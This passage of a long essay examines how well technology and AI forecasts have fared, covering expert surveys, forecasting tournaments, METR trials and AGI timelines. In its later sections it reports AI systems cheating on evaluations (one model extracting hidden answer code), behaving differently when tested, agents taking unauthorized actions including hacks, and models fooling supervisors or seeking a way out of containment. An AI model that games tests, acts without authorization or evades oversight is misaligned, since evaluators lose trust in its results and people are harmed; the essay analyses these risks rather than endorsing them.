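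Consulting more experts doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The National Academies chapter warns that a dominant person or a wish to agree can distort a group's judgement. To prevent this, RAND developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts' poor results in Mullins's study probably come from a long-range forecast that RAND made with this method in 1964.

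### Which errors forecasters could have avoided

Better analysis of existing evidence could have corrected NASA's figure, the clinical investigators' timetables and the solar modellers' minimum costs.

Other questions needed a measurement or a trial, such as whether uranium would sustain a chain reaction or whether the heart drugs would save lives. Even a test would have been of limited use for forecasts of jobs or nuclear growth, because no test can reproduce the next 25 years of an economy.

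Castle Bravo belongs partly in both groups. Only a measurement could have exposed the lithium error, but even without one, analysis could have justified a wider range of predicted yields and made the forecast less overconfident.

### The trap of hindsight

Anyone who sorts errors this way already knows how each case turned out. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the bias as the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed before it happened. The paper gives the example of a doctor who sees a tumour on a recent X-ray and says a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier X-ray that looks normal.

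The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students were told no outcome, and others were told one of four possible outcomes, three of which were false. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that Britain had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, by an average of about 11 percentage points.

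The reported ending also changed which facts students thought were important. Students who read that Britain had won gave more weight to a remark that its officers had learned caution than did students who read that the Gurkhas had won. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, but they still overestimated what they would have known without it.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the 1975 study, lists a success with 890 participants in 2021 and two later failures. The size of the effect in this kind of experiment is therefore uncertain, but researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, and Roese and Vohs cite more than 800 papers on it.

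The Challenger accident shows why hindsight bias matters. Afterward, an investigator knows which part failed and can trace every warning about it. Before the launch, officials saw those warnings among thousands of other unresolved problems. This doesn't excuse NASA's treatment of the O-rings, because engineers had objected to the launch and the rings were visibly not working as designed. But anyone who finds an early warning also has to ask how many similar warnings came to nothing.

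The same question makes some successful forecasters look less reliable. Szilard was right about the chain reaction, but he looked for it in the wrong elements. A government that trusted him in 1934 might have wasted money on the same elements. Counting rocket failures looks more reliable, because NASA could have applied that method to any new rocket without knowing which part would fail.

Telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), but helping them reconstruct what people knew at the time might reduce it. Roese and Vohs report that considering other explanations for an outcome also reduces the bias. *Predicting The Past* (2025) suggests that historians test their accounts by predicting what missing records will show, then checking those predictions when the records appear. For example, someone who believes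 Castle Bravo's designers overlooked lithium-7 could state now how likely it is that papers that are still secret will confirm this.

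## How forecasts of AI have fared so far

Since the 1950s, people have predicted what AI would do by particular dates, many of which have passed. Early forecasters mostly expected too much. More recent ones have often underestimated what AI would do in tests and overestimated what it would do in ordinary work, though there are exceptions to both patterns.

### Simon, Minsky and the hype of the 1960s

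In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after his prediction. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put its arrival between about 1972 and 1989. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

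Muehlhauser (2016) read many of these predictions in their original context. He agreed that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but found that people commonly exaggerate how strong it was. In 1960 Simon made his most quoted prediction, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face, so it isn't clear that he meant human-level AI. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying there would be a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

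Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% thought they would take longer. Nearly 60% expected them by 2022, which was too early by most definitions.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth College conference that launched the field and two arguments by philosophers critical of AI. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. But all five cases were famous, and the 1972 survey didn't ask anyone how confident they were.

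According to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. Some became very doubtful. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints a poll from a 2006 Dartmouth conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of the 123 respondents, 41% said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

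### Researchers who did well in 2016 and badly in 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, and 352 replied. Seven years later the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with what had happened. AI had reached six milestones earlier than they expected and was late on another six. The researchers had also given ranges they were 90% sure of, and only one had failed, because AI still could not beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

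Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers. This time AI reached nine milestones before the median date and none on time or late, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. The new group also gave future dates for things that had already happened. For example, they expected an AI to beat top poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. Some may have assumed they had misunderstood the question, but that would not explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed. They had expected those to take between four and ten years.

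Alexander suspects that the researchers in both years gave a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone who always says "six years" for a problem of medium difficulty will look prescient if it takes six years and foolish if it takes three months, so if he is right, the good results of 2016 were partly luck. The answers partly support him. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date became three years later. It would have become six years later if researchers had repeated the same waiting time, and would not have changed if they had kept to their dates.

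People with more practice at forecasting have also found AI difficult. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. The site's combined forecasts were more accurate than a simple formula based on past frequencies, but their advantage was only about 70% as large on AI questions as on questions in general. This may be because Metaculus asked harder questions about AI.

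### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. It offered 169 superforecasters and subject experts rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, and the institute scored the forecasts on those 38 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

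Four of the 38 concerned AI's performance on tests. Three were benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the chance each group gave to what actually happened.

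| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. The experts gave the olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The experts' overall advantage is much smaller than the roughly 65 to one produced by multiplying the ratios for all four results, because that calculation treats the results as independent. In fact, the same advances in language models raised all four scores.

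The same people overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Earlier energy modellers had underestimated progress in solar panels.

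Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extrapolated the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's and may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend.

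Those rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who assumed no change would have missed every AI result in the table. The tournament therefore supports starting from a trend, but not assuming that AI won't change.

The institute also hoped to learn whose views on humanity's long-term survival deserve most trust. It compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. More accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about AI. Skill at forecasting three years ahead may not carry over to forecasts for 2100, or 38 questions may be too few to separate skill from luck.

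### The expert panel since 2025

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others each month. The panel soon repeated the mistake of underestimating progress on benchmarks. In a survey at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

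A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15. Before GPT-5.2, four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. What AI could do had therefore improved less than the best single score. But the forecast was about the best score, which reached the level expected for 2030 about five years early.

In the spring of 2026, AI nearly reached another level the panel had forecast, this time within weeks. The panelists had to predict the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured as the time a skilled person takes. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the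 survey had closed, a new measurement put the figure at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

A survey published in February 2026 asked when AI would beat a score that superforecasters had set in 2024 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of those who gave early dates thought an AI victory would mean little. The benchmark includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, where AI can use far more data than a person, and with enough AI systems competing, one may win by luck. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objections are reasonable.

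*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute had announced that the best AI systems were statistically level with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people. The panel's forecasts are still open because the AI systems have matched the human forecasters but not beaten them. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters still beat the ten best AI systems in a separate contest, but by a margin that chance could easily explain.

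### Dates for human-level AI

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI, but the predicted dates have changed a great deal and depend on what forecasters were asked to imagine.

| Forecasters | What would have to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13 | AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
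| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus, easier question, July 2026 | AI that passes a college entrance test, interprets ambiguous sentences, plays video games and passes for human in conversation | August 2028 |
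| Metaculus, harder question, July 2026 | AI that answers expert questions, passes programming interviews, assembles a Lego set and passes for human in conversation | October 2032 |

The surveys in the first four rows asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The panel dates further assume that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such an AI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. The chance of seeing such an AI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Without the condition, the median would fall in the late 2050s, judging by the experts' other answers.

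The wording of a question can matter as much as the definition it uses. AI Impacts also asked when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer in 2016 was 2138, 77 years later than the median for every task, although Grace thought the two questions asked the same thing in different ways. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the date for every occupation moved to 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. Their paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, is a RAND review that language models drafted and staff checked. They attribute the gap between the two questions to the time businesses would need to adopt the machines. But the occupation question, as Alexander quotes it, is only about when the machines could be built, so the phrasing probably caused the 77-year gap.

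The forecast date for AI doing every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in one year, just after ChatGPT appeared. Forecasts on Metaculus, however, have recently moved later. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 its forecasters put general AI about five years away, or around 2030, down from 50 years. The harder question's date is now October 2032, though the rounding in "five years" could account for part of the difference. AI was passing benchmarks early during the same period, so the forecasters may have concluded that benchmark scores are a weaker measure of general ability than they once thought. They may also have expected robots that can assemble Lego to take longer.

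Leaders of AI companies give earlier dates than most of these groups. Sarma and colleagues, who define AGI as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, note that some of these leaders expect it within one to four years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than these leaders' predictions. About half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

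### A scenario and a car that were ahead of events

Some forecasters, including people who follow AI closely, have expected it to advance faster than it did. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. Early in 2026 they graded its account of 2025. They judged that most of its general descriptions were on track, but that measurable quantities such as benchmark scores had advanced at only about 65% of the pace they had described. At that pace, 24 months of progress in the scenario would take about 37. Unlike most AI forecasters, they had given enough numbers for anyone to check, though independent grading would have been better.

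Three better-known forecasts, all about driverless cars, proved wrong. In 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and the president of the taxi company Lyft expected most of its rides to be in self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

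In October 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. By the spring of 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in four American metropolitan areas, and it has since expanded to others. A 2015 forecast that paying passengers would ride in driverless cars by 2020 would have been correct. The forecasts that failed were about how many driverless cars there would be, or how soon a car could drive itself anywhere.

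They may have judged reliability from demonstrations. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 kilometres. It has a 98% chance of completing a 20-kilometre demonstration without one, and its passengers will probably be impressed. But a fleet of these cars driving a million kilometres a day would make a thousand such mistakes. To be safe enough for a city, the cars would have to make them thousands of times less often, and more demonstrations would reveal little about how long that improvement will take. Musk was also selling cars, so his forecasts, like NASA's estimate for the shuttle, may have reflected what his organization needed people to believe.

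### An experiment with AI coding tools

Forecasters have also overestimated how much AI would help programmers, at least at first. METR, a research group that measures what AI can do, tested this in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to their large software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use any AI tools or none.

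Machine-learning experts who had read a detailed description of the trial predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 38%, and economists predicted 39%. The programmers in the trial expected a cut of 24%. Instead, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even after finishing, the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They stress that the result applies to experienced people working on mature projects with high standards. Several earlier studies had found that AI saved programmers time, but one that found a 56% gain used a simple, self-contained exercise of a kind that was probably common in the AI's training data. An expert who relied on such studies was using a poor reference class.

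METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

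AI appears to have saved time in the second trial, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These would often have been the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people. Some programmers worked on something else while the AI was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

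Programmers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. That would be a 67% cut in time, compared with 38% at the favourable end of the trial's intervals. Respondents gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2 times, when asked how much more valuable their work had become. These figures are lower because people also use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

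There are good reasons to distrust even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two, and judged that both had exaggerated.

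Records of finished work avoid the problem of self-reports but have other limitations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 41 people working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They produced at least 12 hours' worth of work on about 7% of their working days in the summer of 2025 and on 25% in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI says this suggests that AI is helping them more but does not prove it, because nobody knows how long the work would have taken without AI.

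The experts of early 2025 were wrong about the AI tools of the time. It is unclear whether they would be wrong about today's tools, because METR can no longer find enough programmers willing to work without them.

### Whether forecasters underestimate tests and overestimate effects

The tournament and the panel suggest that forecasters expect too little of AI on benchmarks, while driverless cars and the first METR trial suggest that they expect too much of it in practice. Radiology fits this pattern, since software did well in tests on many kinds of scan while hospitals hired more radiologists. A plausible reason is that benchmarks contain tasks that somebody can define and score, and developers work hard to raise the scores. Useful work also includes tasks that nobody has written down, and companies may have to reorganize before they gain much from AI, as factories did with electric motors.

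Forecasters could have made better use of benchmark history. Sarma and colleagues report that AI often reaches the top of leading benchmarks within two years of their release. A panel member who had used earlier benchmarks as a reference class might not have expected a score of only 33% five years later.

Several pieces of evidence do not fit the pattern:

- *AI 2027* put benchmark scores too high.
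- The researchers of 2016 were as often too early as too late.
- Simon overestimated how soon computers would master chess, which is as well defined as any benchmark.
- AI forecasters seem to have carried their skill from tests into practice. According to the Hindustan Times, one company's system has made a 6% gain since June on $100,000 that it bet in a prediction market, though a few months of betting is a short record and unsuccessful firms have less reason to publish theirs.

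Who made the forecasts may also explain part of the pattern. Superforecasters and academics made most of the low forecasts about benchmarks. Many of the high forecasts about products came from executives selling those products, who might have been too optimistic about benchmark scores too if they had forecast them. The METR trial is the best evidence against this explanation, because the economists, mostly academics and doctoral students with no AI products to sell, also expected too much from AI. But the trial tested only one use of AI, in one kind of work, over five months.

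A fairer comparison would have the same people forecast both benchmarks and effects. The 2022 tournament did this, and its next questions close in 2030. They cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, the share of the American economy made up by software and information services, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that last outcome a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

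## Which lessons carry over to AI, and how to forecast by them

Both people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it appeal to history. The political scientists Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the two groups disagree mainly about how technology changes over the long run, and only partly about AI itself. They trace the dispute to three questions that they think science cannot settle: whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, continue steadily or stall.

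Forecasters have made mistakes with both exponential and S-shaped curves. The American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis, who thinks growth always levels off, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so forecasters cannot tell from early data which of the two a technology is following.

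We can test part of the dispute, however, by checking the premises of three common arguments about AI against the earlier cases or recent measurements.

### Whether AGI could arrive without warning

The argument from past surprises goes like this:

1. Leading physicists doubted that anyone could release nuclear energy only a few years before the first reactor ran.
2. They could not tell how close it was, because nobody yet knew how to do it.
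3. AI researchers do not yet know how to build AGI.
4. They may therefore be unable to tell when it is close.

We can't tell from one famous failure how often experts are surprised. But the best objection to applying that failure to AI is that nobody could observe a half-working reactor in early 1939, whereas AI systems improve gradually and researchers test each new model. If AGI comes through steady improvement, people who follow the tests should get some warning.

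Outsiders may get little warning that AI progress is speeding up. In November 2026 METR, which had been studying AI's effect on the speed of research at Anthropic, concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Some of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders could not have seen it in public test scores. A company's staff may therefore get a warning months before anyone else.

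If the argument is sound, it supports a wide range of dates for AGI, including some that most experts would find surprisingly soon. It doesn't favour the early dates, because someone who can't tell whether AGI is close can't rule out that it is far away. Szilard, for example, knew in 1933 what he was looking for and still spent five years on the wrong elements.

### Whether AI will spread slowly

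The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a more reassuring lesson from history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In outline, they argue:

1. Technologies such as electricity took decades to change the economy, because people and organizations had to change how they worked.
2. The effects of AI also depend on people and organizations changing how they work.
3. AI will therefore transform the economy over decades, even if AI systems themselves improve quickly.

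The histories of the electric motor and radiology support this. The strongest objection is that AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for others to adopt it. Better AI would then speed up the research that produces the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

Whether this feedback runs away depends on how much each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to develop. If each one after that takes half as long as the one before, the waits are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and every generation arrives within 24 months. If each takes 90% as long, ten generations need about 78 months. If research problems become harder as fast as AI becomes more helpful, every generation still takes 12 months. Research does tend to get harder. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about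 every 13 years across many fields.

The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken at face value, the 1.9 and 80% figures mean that without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18).

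There are several reasons to be cautious about this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Anthropic's employees said AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this little weight, and METR's own trial with programmers is a good reason to distrust such reports. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic had been behind its competitors and was partly catching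 up.

Some forecasters changed their minds anyway. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo judged that events were running behind his *AI 2027* scenario, but he later wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him but reports that most people who share his worries still think the extreme dangers are years away, not months.

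The METR report is evidence about how fast AI improves inside one company, and Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is about how fast it changes everything else, so both could be right. Anthropic could double its pace of research while hospitals kept hiring radiologists. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a record test result will not by itself persuade companies to hand over control. But slow adoption offers little protection against accidents or misuse, because a single system can do harm before most firms have bought one. Slow adoption would also matter less if AI became able to do the reorganizing that adoption requires.

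### Whether ordinary engineering can control neural networks

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt drew his lesson from complex systems in general:

1. When the parts of a system adapt to one another, simple attempts to control it often have unintended results, as when a new road makes traffic worse.
2. Neural networks, and the people and software that interact with them, form such systems.
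3. Standard engineering methods, such as dividing a machine into separate modules and adding backups, either do not address these difficulties or are hard to apply.
4. Developers therefore need other safeguards as well.

To support the second step, Steinhardt noted that neural networks acquire new abilities as they grow, and that researchers found some unwanted behaviors, such as flattering the user, only through large automated tests. Among other safeguards, he proposed supervising models carefully from the start of training, because a model that first learns to fool careless supervisors might keep getting better at it as the supervision improves. He also conceded that artificial neurons, unlike drivers, are not agents with their own aims, and that the worst of these problems were not yet common.

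One reader objected that the first step is nearly circular if "complex" just means hard to understand. The reader also pointed out that most of Steinhardt's examples involve a single attempt at control, whereas engineers can watch the result and try again. Weather forecasters improved this way, but trying again helps less if the first failure is a disaster.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, gives a broader reply in *How to tame a complex system* (The Roots of Progress), though he discusses nature and does not mention AI. He argues that people can control a system without predicting it, as long as it has "known variability". Nobody can predict the next flood, but engineers can find out how high the river rises once in a hundred years and build the levee higher than that. A surgeon does not need to know which germs are on a scalpel, because a steam steriliser kills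 them all.

The levee works only if the river's past is a good guide to its future. Even then, a levee just high enough to hold back a once-a-century flood has a 26% chance of being too low at some point in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). AI companies release new models every few months, so one model's record may be a poor guide to the next. Castle Bravo's planners had a similar problem when they used the fallout from Mike as a guide. The steriliser is a more promising example, because it works on germs that nobody has identified. A similar safeguard for AI would strictly limit which computers a system can reach, whatever it is trying to do. Unlike germs, however, a capable AI system might search for a way out. Crawford is right that unpredictable systems can be controlled, but his examples do not show how large a safety margin AI needs.

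### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

AI could spread faster than electric motors did, because a company can run another copy of a model as soon as it has a computer free, whereas a reactor takes years to build and a radiologist takes years to train. Copying also makes failures less independent, because every copy has the same faults. A thousand copies that check one another's work may all miss the same mistake, just as cold weather can stiffen both a valve and its backup.

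AI developers also get fast feedback on some kinds of work. A computer can check a program or a mathematical answer automatically, and developers train models by rewarding the attempts that succeed. Work such as choosing a research direction is much harder to check, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Programming ability may therefore improve through many quick trials, as solar panels did, while judgement improves more slowly.

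Testing is less dependable with AI. Lithium-7 reacts with a neutron the same way in a laboratory as in a bomb, but an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. It may also cheat, so a high score may show that it is good at exploiting the test. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

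Developers have commonly rated the risk of serious harm from their own models as low. Yet in 2026 AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, took actions that nobody had authorized, including several widely reported hacks. These incidents do not by themselves prove the ratings wrong. A low rating may refer only to catastrophes, and nobody can score it if it has no number. A rare fault can also cause frequent incidents when companies run agents at large scale. If agents misbehave once in a million runs, ten million runs a day will produce about ten incidents daily.

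The incidents are still evidence of danger. Like the damaged O-rings on the shuttle, they show that a safeguard did not work as its designers intended, and the lack of a disaster so far does not mean there is a margin of safety.

A developer's rating can also go out of date quickly. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold Anthropic set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached it. METR estimated that AI was doubling the pace of progress in October, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold had apparently been crossed. Anthropic may still have been right in August, since it finished training newer models after that, and METR's range extends down to a 1.3-fold speedup.

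### A forecast of METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure of AI is the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take, then has an AI model attempt the same tasks several times. The model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI may finish them much faster.

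In early 2026 METR measured a time horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

horizon after t days = 16 hours × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time in days. The estimate of d depends on which past models the forecaster includes. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the trend on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts METR's data, gives 129 days since 2023, or a little over four months.

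| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Time horizon in early 2027 | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.1 | about 270 hours | 7 |
| 4 months | 3 | about 130 hours | 3 |
| 196 days | 1.9 | about 58 hours | 1.5 |

All three forecasts start from the same figure, yet the highest is almost five times the lowest. The starting figure is also doubtful, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. To locate a model's limit, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and a model that solves some of the hardest tasks available leaves few that it can't do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Starting from 5 hours with the slowest doubling time gives 18 hours a year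 later, and starting from 66 hours with the fastest gives more than 1,100.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. OpenAI released Astra in September, roughly half a year after METR tested Claude Mythos Preview. Over that period, the doubling times in the table give task lengths of about 66, 45 and 31 hours, and a 40-hour week is closest to the middle figure. This is a rough check, because the report is second-hand and METR had changed the tasks. From 40 hours in September, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 130 hours by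 March 2027.

None of these figures is a forecast of what AI will do to jobs or the economy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs:

- The times are for people new to a project, who work more slowly than those who know it well.
- The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.
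- Each task has clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, which most jobs do not.

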